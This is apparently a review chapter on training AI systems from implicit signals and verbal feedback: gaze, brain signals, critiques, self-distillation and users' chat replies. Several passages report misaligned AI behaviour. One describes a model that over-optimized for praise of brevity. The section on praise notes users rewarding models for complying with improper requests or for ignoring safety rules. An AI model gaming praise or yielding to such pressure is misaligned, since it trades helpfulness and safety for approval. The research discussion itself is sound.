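Some research predicts readers' gaze instead of measuring it. Lee, Kim and colleagues' *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a program to predict from the text how long people would look at each word, and gives these predictions to a reward model as an additional input. Spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, much as a reader's attention spreads, raised accuracy from about 69% to 75% in the best setting. This may improve reward models, but gaze computed from the text contains nothing about what a particular reader thinks, so it isn't a channel from a user to a machine.

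### Brain signals

When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A program estimated the probability that the person had perceived an error, and the arm received 1 minus that probability as part of its reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none when it was rewarded only for success and for avoiding collisions, and 54% when it had a detailed reward function written by hand.

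But the signals came from earlier recordings of 12 people watching a different robot, not this arm, so presumably some rule matched the recordings to the arm's movements. The program classified most people's signals with 70% to 90% accuracy, though for some it did little better than chance. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning than with sparse reward on a reaching task, but how often the arm succeeded depended on how much weight the designers gave the brain signals.

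*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) used light to measure blood oxygen in people's brains as they watched an agent, and could distinguish levels of the agent's performance from these measurements. Participants reported less mental effort when watching than when playing themselves, which supports the claim that such feedback is easy to give, although they still had to watch the agent and wear a device on the head.

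### Performed reactions and privacy

People who know that a machine is reading their reactions can change how they react. In Li and colleagues' study, visitors moved their mouths more when they thought their expressions counted. But a deliberate smile is intentional feedback, like pressing a button, and takes some of the same effort. Cui and colleagues also warn that people might perform reactions to manipulate a machine that others depend on, such as a robot navigating a busy hospital corridor.

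The opposite risk is that people don't know they are being monitored. A button sends only what its user decides to send, whereas a camera also records the user's mood and anyone else in the room. Cui and colleagues point out that a company could film people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their beliefs about sensitive subjects and make the messages more persuasive. Mouse tracking is even harder to notice because it needs no camera, and any website can do it. Chang and colleagues, who had their workers' consent and stored no video, acknowledge that their results might encourage companies to track people without asking.

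Designers can limit what they collect. The face-valuing agent used only 23 points on the face. A prosthetic hand could turn these points into an estimate of approval on its own processor and delete the image immediately. This would protect the owner from anyone who later obtained the data, but the hand would still have to monitor the owner's face whenever it was learning.

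## The view that people should explain in words what was wrong

A camera can show that the hand's owner dislikes a grip, but not that the owner has a sore wrist. In a few seconds, the owner can say "hold anything heavy from below", a rule that also covers objects the hand has never held. The owner can also say which part of an action was wrong ("the grip was right, but you closed too early") or set a constraint ("never touch the rim"), while choosing exactly what to reveal.

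A score loses most of the detail in an explanation. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), Luo, Liu and colleagues give the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos. Both might earn 0.8, although the first writer should cut and the second should proofread. In theory, an explanation can be far more useful than a score, as with the combination lock, which is much easier to open when someone names the first wrong step.

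The machine has to understand the sentence, however, and for a long time that was the main obstacle.

### Early attempts to infer wishes from remarks

Before large language models were widely available, researchers built much of this understanding by hand. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people for a game in which one player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. After each eight-second round, the teacher could write whatever they liked.

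The researchers then built programs to take the learner's place. Each remark goes through two steps. A standard program scores how positive the remark is, and a second one works out which features of the game it is about. The learner assumes that

$$\zeta = f\cdot w + \text{noise}$$

where ζ is the sentiment score, *w* lists the unknown values of the features, and *f* shows how much the remark concerns each of them. At the start every value is estimated at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5.

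One teacher wrote "The light-blue squares are high valued", which had a sentiment score of 13. The remark concerns a single feature, so the new estimate for blue squares is 13 × 25/(25 + 0.5), or about 12.7, and the other estimates stay at 0. "Keep it up excellent" scored 17, but, much like a press of a reward button, it concerns whatever the robot has just done. If the robot had collected blue squares and yellow circles in equal numbers, the same calculation would raise both estimates to about 16, even if the circles were worthless.

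A learner that stops there is a literal listener. Sumers and colleagues also built a pragmatic listener, based on two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that teachers mention what matters, so after the remark about blue squares, the pragmatic listener also lowers its estimates for everything else. The second is that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", is a recommendation. The literal listener would detect no sentiment in those two words and estimate the value of pink circles at about zero.

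With real people teaching, the literal listener averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score over ten rounds, and the pragmatic listener averaged 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, averaged 44.3%. Two simple assumptions about conversation therefore closed most of the gap between the literal listener and human learners.

A person's wording can also reveal a preference that their choice leaves unclear. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking system "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one. The choice alone doesn't show whether the customer likes JetBlue or likes paying more. But because they said "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", they probably care about the airline. A program that made this kind of inference from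 people's messages was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than programs that treated the messages only as descriptions of a choice.

This kind of inference can go too far. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated an expert advising a mushroom picker. The expert has some number of mushroom patches in mind, *H*, and chooses the words that maximise

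$$U = U_{\text{present}} + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

where the two terms are the picker's expected rewards in the patch in front of them and in a typical later one. An expert thinking only of the present patch will often say "pick that one", or exaggerate and call spotted mushrooms delicious because the best one here happens to have spots. Experts with more than two patches in mind used only descriptions, and these became more truthful as *H* grew.

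A pragmatic picker infers from the words what values the expert must have had in mind. If it overestimates *H*, it treats a hint about one patch as a general rule and does worse than a literal listener. Estimating *H* along with the values reduced this risk. The same problem arises when the owner of a prosthetic hand says "take it by the handle", which might apply to this mug, to full mugs or to all mugs.

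All these programs needed a programmer to list features in advance, such as colours and shapes or airlines and prices. None of them could have used a remark about a sore wrist unless wrists were on the list. Modern language models don't need such a list.

### Self-distillation

A language model can often follow feedback in its prompt, but it makes the same mistake again in the next conversation, when the feedback is no longer there. Self-distillation is a way to make the improvement last by training the model to do without the feedback what it does after seeing it.

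The model receives a request *x* and writes an answer *y*. Someone supplies a comment *o*. The same model then goes through *y* again with the comment in its prompt and recalculates, at each position, how likely every possible next token is. Call the original probability of a token *p*(*v*) and the new one *q*(*v*). A standard measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ is

$$D=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

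which is zero only when they are identical. Training holds *q* fixed and changes the model so that *D* shrinks.

Differentiating *D* gives a sum over tokens. Each term is *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)) multiplied by the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. The remaining terms cancel, because probabilities always add up to 1. Shrinking *D* means moving the opposite way, so the procedure is a policy gradient in which each token has its own advantage:

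$$A_t(v)=\log \pi(v\mid x,o,y_{<t})-\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model's probability and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *t*. Summing this over the tokens the model wrote gives log π(*y*|*x*,*o*) − log π(*y*|*x*), which measures how much more or less likely the comment makes the whole answer.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give an example. They asked a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. Python's `range` stops one short of its second number, so this includes *n*. The comment was "Don't include n." Suppose the probabilities for the token after `n` were as follows:

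| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| `)` | 0.08 | 0.93 | +2.45 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Training makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely. The comment changes nothing in most of the answer, so the advantages there are close to zero. A bad reward for the same answer would have given every token the same negative advantage, including the correct function name. The comment doesn't mention a plus sign, but the model uses what it has learned about Python to connect the complaint to the token that caused it.

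### Learning from error messages

Hübotter and colleagues tested their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), mainly on programming. After each attempt, a program ran the model's code and returned a message like those on coding websites, such as "division by zero" with the line and input that caused it. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the model also received that solution.

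A model with eight billion parameters, trained with SDPO and without help from a stronger model, reached 48.8% accuracy on 131 recent contest problems. The same model reached 41.2% with GRPO, a standard policy gradient method that uses only rewards. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts as GRPO to reach that 41.2%.

The error messages explain only part of the improvement. After 60 training steps, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Messages alone therefore did no better than reward, although GRPO's figure comes from a slightly longer run, but they added nearly six points when the model also had a working solution. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use without any messages, using only successful attempts for comparison. It still averaged about 70%, against 67% for GRPO, so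 some of the benefit comes from grading tokens separately rather than from words.

Messages help most when every attempt fails and the model therefore learns nothing from rewards. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. They used SDPO to train the model on each problem separately, using the messages from its failures. This produced a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the original model and 36% for keeping the messages in the prompt without any training. The sample was small, and the researchers had kept only problems that at least one method could solve. But on most of the hard problems, the model never wrote a correct program after seeing the feedback only once, so it must have been accumulating small corrections.

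Self-distillation depends on how well the model can understand what went wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with reward. The teacher can also drift, since it is the same model as the student. When the teacher's parameters changed freely along with the student's, accuracy peaked at 36% and training eventually broke down. Holding the teacher close to its original state raised the peak to 51%.

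Hübotter and colleagues mention judges' comments as another suitable kind of feedback, but all the messages in these experiments came from running code, and a person's comments are more like a teacher's notes in the margin than an error log.

### A large model as critic

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written critiques to train a language model. The learner was a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. For each answer, the critic wrote up to 200 words on what was wrong and how to improve it. The learner received critiques only in training, and was tested on its first attempt without one.

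Their first method is another form of self-distillation. The learner answers, reads the critique and writes a revised answer. It then trains to produce the revised answer directly from the original request. SDPO regrades the tokens of the old answer, whereas this method uses a new answer and weights it by

$$A = R(\text{revised answer}) - \text{average } R(\text{first attempts})$$

where *R* is the reward. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, so their average is 0.25. A correct revision then has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Subtracting the average for the revisions, the more usual choice, would go wrong when the critic is good. If all eight revisions were right, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the learner would gain nothing from eight correct answers to a problem it usually fails.

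The second method trains the learner to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary training on rewards. The learner never practises the correction, but it has a critique to predict after every attempt, including failed ones that earn no reward. Song and colleagues show that with rewards alone, if a fraction ε of attempts succeed, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of the direction in which to improve. A learner that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers when the critic is gone, and a few rounds of this improved them further.

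The table shows accuracy on the first attempt, with no critique. "Reward and critiques" means ordinary reward training in which the learner saw critiques and revised its answers, but did nothing special to learn from them.

| Task | Untrained | Reward only | Reward and critiques | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
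| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500, after training on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

In Knights and Knaves, the learner must work out which of five islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. In Shortest Path, it must find a route through a small grid with obstacles, and in Binary Matrix, it must find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and DAPO and DeepMath are collections of training problems.

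The middle column shows that a learner can have access to critiques without learning from them. On Shortest Path, the learner in that column got 84% right after reading a critique but only 38% on its first attempt, so it had learned to use advice but not to retain it. Binary Matrix is an exception, since this simple training was nearly enough there.

The gains on mathematics are much smaller, between two and eight points over reward alone. The critiques themselves were useful there, raising the untrained learner's score from 38% to 58% on its second attempt. Song and colleagues point out that the puzzles in training closely resembled those in the test. Advice on how to search one grid also works for the next, but correcting a number theory problem probably helps little with a geometry problem. This is the same distinction as between an owner whose preferences follow a rule and one who wants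 something different for every object.

Story writing gave another interesting result. On a scale of 1 to 10, with a language model as judge, training on reward alone brought the learner's stories to 6.83 and self-distillation to 8.80. Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, a method that uses feedback only to rewrite the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. It reached 8.25 on stories but just 0.055 on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model. Much of what a critic wants from a story may fit into a paragraph of instructions, whereas nobody can instruct a weak reasoner to reason well. If people's tastes are like this, an owner's remarks may need no training at all, only a place where the hand can keep them. (The same method did worse than the untrained model on a broader set of writing tasks, so instructions of this kind may not travel far.)

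Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a single sentence stating only whether the learner's answer was correct. The learner still got a second attempt and trained on the result. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, self-distillation worked clearly worse with this sentence than with the full critiques, so the extra attempt alone can't explain the gains. Under ordinary reward training, the choice of feedback made little difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves, because the learner wasn't retaining either kind.

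### Learning from comments without a reward

Both of Song and colleagues' methods still use rewards, but Luo and colleagues tried to do without them. Their feedback-conditional policy learns from triples of a request, an answer and a comment on the answer. In training, the comment is placed before the request, and the model learns to write the answer that received that comment. To get a good answer after training, the user puts a favourable comment, such as "correct and clear", before the request.

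This works because of Bayes' rule. If π<sub>0</sub> is the original model, then the trained model should give an answer *y* to a request *x* with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)$$

where *c* is the comment and the last term is the chance that *y* would draw it. Suppose the original model writes a muddled answer nine times in ten and a clear one otherwise, and that critics write "correct and clear" about 10% of the muddled answers and 90% of the clear ones. The products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the trained model writes each kind half the time. In a second stage the model produces answers this way, receives new comments on them and trains again. The products are then 0.05 and 0.45, and clear answers make up 90%.

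The model also learns from bad answers, which show it what draws complaints. On MATH500, a model trained this way scored 68.5% when asked for answers that would earn fully positive comments and 17.1% when asked for answers that would earn fully negative ones.

In the main experiment, a small commercial model, GPT-5-nano, scored mathematics answers and wrote comments on them. The feedback-conditional policy averaged 38.7% on five tests, compared with 38.4% for GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's scores, and 27.0% for the untrained model. Luo and colleagues still used scores to pick out the favourable comments and correctness to select the answers for the first stage, but the training itself contained no reward.

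Training also became unstable because some of the favourable comments praised answers for being concise. The model wrote shorter answers, received that praise, and then trained on answers that were shorter still. Luo and colleagues solved this by removing comments about length, but the failure suggests that an agent can over-optimize for written praise as well as for a numerical reward.

### Practising how to take advice

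These methods are meant to produce a model that no longer needs the comment. But a hand's owner will still be around to give more comments, so a hand that makes better use of each one would also be valuable. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. The term "social meta-learning" comes from developmental psychology, where it refers to how children learn to learn from other people.

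A student model tries to solve a problem in a conversation with a teacher model, which has information the student lacks, such as the correct answer or the results of running the student's code. In training, each conversation lasts up to four turns and earns a single reward based on whether the student reaches a correct solution. Each comment from the teacher affects only the conversation it appears in, but over many conversations the reward trains the student to make use of such comments in general.

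Cook and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. In tests it kept improving over ten turns, although it had practised with only four. A model trained on single answers with a similar amount of computing did about as well on the first turn, then fell further and further behind. Training on mathematics also made a model better at using comments on its code, and training on code made it better at using comments on its mathematics.

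The skill also carried over to a different kind of conversation, in which a simulated user revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece, as people often do when they explain what they want. The untrained model solved 62.7% of the problems, the model trained on single answers solved 63.7%, and the model trained in conversation solved 69.9%. All three solved more than 90% when they received the whole problem at once.

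### How much of the gain is the critic's knowledge

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the critic had nearly thirty times as many parameters as the learner and was instructed to give concrete hints. Some of the hints were complete solutions, which made them demonstrations written as comments. In one Shortest Path example, the learner answers that no route exists, and the critique lists the correct route square by square. The learner only has to translate the squares into "right, down, down, down".

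In an example from Knights and Knaves, the critique reveals less of the answer. The critic objects that the learner has assumed what it had to prove, and suggests testing assumptions with a truth table. In its revised answer, the learner correctly identifies all five islanders without building the table or testing any assumption. It describes several things one might do and then states the result. Since the reward depends only on the final answer, training would reinforce this empty reasoning along with the correct conclusion.

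The control with only "correct" and "incorrect" can't separate the two explanations, because it removed both the detail in the feedback and the critic's knowledge. A better test would train the learner directly on the critic's own solutions. If that worked as well as the critiques, the larger model's knowledge would explain the gain, and it would hardly matter whether the learner received it as critiques or solutions. Song and colleagues don't include this comparison.

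The other experiments give some idea of the answer. Luo and colleagues' experiment comes closest to holding knowledge constant, because one judge supplied both the comments and the scores. The comments gained almost nothing there, but the examples shown are general, like "correct and clear" or "incoherent", so they contained little more than a score did. Hübotter and colleagues used no larger model and gained 7.6 points over reward, compared with 43 to 51 points on Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. In Cook and colleagues' study, a stronger teacher gave an untrained student more useful advice, but in training it taught the student only about as well as a copy of the student that had been given the answer.

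These results suggest that comments help when they contain specific information the learner lacked, such as an input that crashes the program or an answer key, and that merely putting a verdict into words adds little.

This is encouraging for using language to convey a person's wishes. The owner always has knowledge that the hand lacks about how they like to hold a mug, so a critic that knows more than the learner is realistic here, even if it may look like an unfair advantage in mathematics. The experiments don't show whether an ordinary person can pass that knowledge on as well as a large language model given 200 words.

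### Hurried, vague and mistaken people

Song and colleagues trained on 19,800 puzzles of each kind, with eight first attempts at each puzzle. That required up to 158,400 critiques for each kind, although correct answers did not need revising. A person writing one critique a minute would need 66 weeks of full-time work. One owner's preferences are a much smaller subject than logic, but with numbers this large, a person can't simply replace the critic in these methods as they stand.

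Even when they have time, people often leave out the useful part. Teachers in Sumers and colleagues' shape game could write anything, with no time limit, but only 34% of rounds contained a description of what was valuable, while 63% contained praise or criticism of what the learner had just done. Teachers tended to give descriptions at first and then switch to "good job" as the learner improved. Such praise often told the learner little more than pressing a reward button would have, which is reasonable once things are going well.

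Vague comments seem to do less damage. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write every comment twice, once like a professional reviewer and once like an ordinary user ("That looks right to me"). Accuracy was 2.5 points lower after training on the casual version than on the professional one, but still 5.8 points higher than before training. However, the same model wrote both versions, so the casual comments imitated how people write but not their mistakes, such as saying "that looks right to me" about a wrong answer.

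Mistaken comments are more dangerous, and some methods handle them better than others. In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, a bad critique leads to a revision that fails the check, and the negative advantage teaches the learner to avoid such revisions. SDPO has no such filter, so a misleading comment leads the model to make the tokens it counts against less likely, even if they were good. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not learn from misleading feedback. For personal taste, there is usually no independent check, since only the person who made a careless remark could correct it.

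A model can generalize too broadly even from an accurate comment. In the programming example, someone asked for "all numbers from 1 to n", and the model reasonably included *n*. The comment "Don't include n" described what this person wanted on this occasion, but self-distillation trains the model to leave *n* out whenever it sees the same request, whoever makes it. This is harder to undo than a misreading of a comment that is still in the prompt, where the model could reconsider it. An owner who says "take it by the handle" while looking at a full mug could prevent the problem by adding "when it's full", but may see no need to.

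## Training deployed systems on users' ratings and conversations

Most of the feedback described so far came from study participants or from a language model standing in for them. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users also get feedback from people who only want an answer to their question. Some click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and many more say in their next message that the answer was too long or that the code didn't run. Companies can train their models on both the ratings and the messages. But they don't control who reacts or why, and a model trained this way may learn to please people rather than help them.

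### How rarely people rate answers

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The study covered 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. They sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. Only 2% of their conversations contained a rating. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a slightly higher rate on a public website where a language model comments on research papers. Users voted 1.5% of the comments up and 1.0% down.

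A large company can still collect plenty of ratings. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one conversation in 10,000 over a year and found about 60,000 rated answers that the user had followed with another message, which scales up to some 600 million. The shortage matters more when a system has to learn about one person. Google's developers gave about one rating for every two people in nine weeks. At that rate, a developer would take nearly five years to give the 15 judgements from which Shenfeld and colleagues' system learned a volunteer's preferences.

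The people who do give ratings may not be typical. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts and screened other candidates by asking whether they had given feedback, so the survey can't show how common feedback is. Among respondents who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is far above 2% of conversations, so either a few enthusiasts do much of the rating or people overestimate how often they do it. Most respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools seriously before ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the buttons.

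Only 29% had ever written a comment to go with a rating. Their most common motive was contributing to AI development, followed by commenting on their own use of the system and reporting faults. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. Almost everyone found the buttons easy to use, so difficulty doesn't explain why ratings are rare. Nam and colleagues think people have no reason to interrupt their work to give one.

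Ratings may also miss the worst answers. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose thumbs ratings for an unhelpful answer. But when an answer seemed harmful or the fault looked technical, some saw the thumbs as only a vote and looked for a way to report the problem instead. Some wanted to tell the chatbot directly. Most participants liked the alternatives to thumbs even less, and one complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray".

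### Learning from the next message

Many users tell the chatbot what they think of its answers without being asked. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, so tone provided a signal 13 times as often as ratings did. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. Tone alone gives no more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but users also explain in their messages what was wrong.

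Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on those words using the self-distillation method that Hübotter and colleagues applied to error messages, with the user's next message in place of the error. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Training then makes the words after "YES" less likely.

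The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that people shared in exchange for free access. Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly used WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 WildFeedback conversations contained a follow-up, which gave about 50,000 combinations of a request, an answer and the user's next message.

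The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge rates a model's answers above reference answers, with a correction for length. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check. The hard prompts are mathematics and coding tasks from ArenaHard, also judged by a language model. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
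|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, selected chats | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected chats | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The larger model improved slightly on every benchmark when it learned from the selected chats. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means the model followed the instructions in about six more. The smaller model gained far more on AlpacaEval but did worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less able to interpret what a user's reply implies about the answer, much as Hübotter and colleagues found with error messages. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, mostly gained a little.

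### Whether the replies caused the gains

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out one way the model could have improved without learning from what users said, which is by copying good answers from the chats. When they trained the smaller model to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2.

This doesn't rule out a benefit from the procedure itself. Almost any extra message in the prompt, along with the instruction to use it, might push the model towards more careful answers. The obvious control is to give each answer a reply from an unrelated conversation, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no such test. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026) uses controls of this kind on a related method, in which the model learns by seeing a worked solution. One control substitutes the solution to an unrelated problem, and others scramble the words of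 the problem.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the replies mattered. The random chats contained less feedback than the selected ones, and training on them brought smaller gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at individual examples. When a user who had asked for an email to a teammate next asked for 27 × 4, the model's predictions for the email hardly changed, so there was almost nothing to learn. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" became much less likely. But these two dozen examples were only illustrations, and unrelated messages occasionally made the original answer slightly more likely.

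The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than it looks. Kleine Buening and colleagues reason that, under idealised assumptions, it maximises the user's hidden reward *r*. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, they show that the average advantage over the possible replies *o* is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid x,y)\,\big[\log P(o\mid x,y)-\log P(o\mid x)\big]=r(x,y)-c(x,y)$$

The last term depends on the answer, so it can't be ignored, though they treat it as just a normalisation. The left side measures how much the answer affects what the user says next, whether or not the user is pleased. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and one always gets the reply "thanks" while the other always gets "that's wrong". Each reply then has an overall probability of one half, and both answers have the same average advantage, log 2.

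The problem is the assumption that the model treats the reply as evidence about which answer came before it. If it did, "that's wrong" would make the wrong answer more likely. This is how Luo and colleagues got bad answers when they asked for ones that would draw complaints. In practice, the model is prompted to use the reply as guidance, so the method depends on how well the model follows instructions, and experiments have to show whether it works.

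The experiments on personal preferences used simulated users. In one, Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-8B chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the trained model's style soon reversed too. In another experiment, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both user and judge, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

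These simulated users commented on every answer and had instructions to mention only their preferences. Real users complain about one thing, forget another and change the subject. The trained model also only roughly matched, and sometimes beat, a model without this training that had a description of the user's tastes in its prompt. An owner who can describe what they want in a sentence may not need to train the model.

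### What users' replies leave unclear

A user's next message often contains feedback, but the feedback is messy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback, most of it negative, in the user's second message in 30 of them. Nam and colleagues detected a positive or negative tone in only 8% of messages. The difference is partly because Liu and colleagues counted any rephrased request or demand for more detail as feedback. A language model that Liu and colleagues tested as a detector missed nearly two thirds of the messages that contained feedback.

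Praise can be a worse guide than complaints. In both WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that some users thanked a model for not refusing an improper request, or encouraged it while trying to persuade it to ignore its safety rules. A system that reinforced whatever earned praise would learn to comply with such requests.

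They therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about, taking each complaint into account, and then trained a weaker model on the rewritten answers. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions.

Even people have trouble judging from a message whether its writer was satisfied. Chatterji and colleagues had annotators sort messages into good, bad and unknown. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.20, and a program's agreement with their majority was 0.14. The annotators didn't see the chatbot's answer, which made the task harder. But the program did see it, and its labels matched users' own ratings only when the rating was a thumbs-up. The next message was then 9.5 times as likely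 to be labelled good as bad. After a thumbs-down, when people often carry on politely, the two labels were about equally common.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that flawed tests make the replies look worse than they are. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and had a language model plant an error in each, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a comment on the error. They also tried this on 1,000 real conversations.

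| Share of answers in which the model fixed the problem | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Yet when a strong language model compared the two versions of each real answer, it generally preferred the one written without feedback. Even when only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A judge that can't tell what the user needed seems to choose based on style. Liu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. A program that scored rewritten answers preferred those that used the user's complaint over those written from scratch only 19% of the time when it couldn't see the complaint, and 48% when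 it could.

The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. A language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human checker's. It also checked for what the complaint had asked for, which favours a version written with the complaint in view. And these experiments tested rewriting, not training. Still, they are a good reason to distrust benchmarks whose judge isn't shown what the user wanted. AlpacaEval is one such benchmark, so it could understate what Kleine Buening and colleagues' models learned about users, or reward changes in style that no user asked for.

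Before testing on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone making the same request, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% passed. The rest are noise to a company training one model for everybody, but they may be the more valuable half for a machine with one owner, because they contain information that general data could not have supplied.

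### Treating different replies differently

Self-distillation on the whole message doesn't make this distinction, so after enough vegan complaints, the model might leave the cheese out of everyone's pasta. In August 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system, SLIFT, splits each reply into separate points and compares each point with the original request. Let *V* be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the request.

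- A point is a "Fix" if every answer in *V* meets it, as with the correction of a factual error or a reminder of a length limit the user had already set.
- It is a "Spec" if only some answers in *V* meet it. A user who asked for an explanation might add that they'd like an analogy from the kitchen.
- Anything else is "Null", including unrelated requests, contradictions of the original request and remarks too vague to act on.

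If an owner asks a prosthetic hand to pick up a mug, "you dropped it" is a Fix, "take it by the handle" is a Spec, and "what's the time?" is Null.

SLIFT trains a separate add-on to the model for each of the first two categories and does not train either one on Null points. The Generalist is trained on Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, and these corrections apply to all its answers. The Specialist is trained on Specs. It takes the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or outputs what to add, in which case the Generalist revises the answer once.

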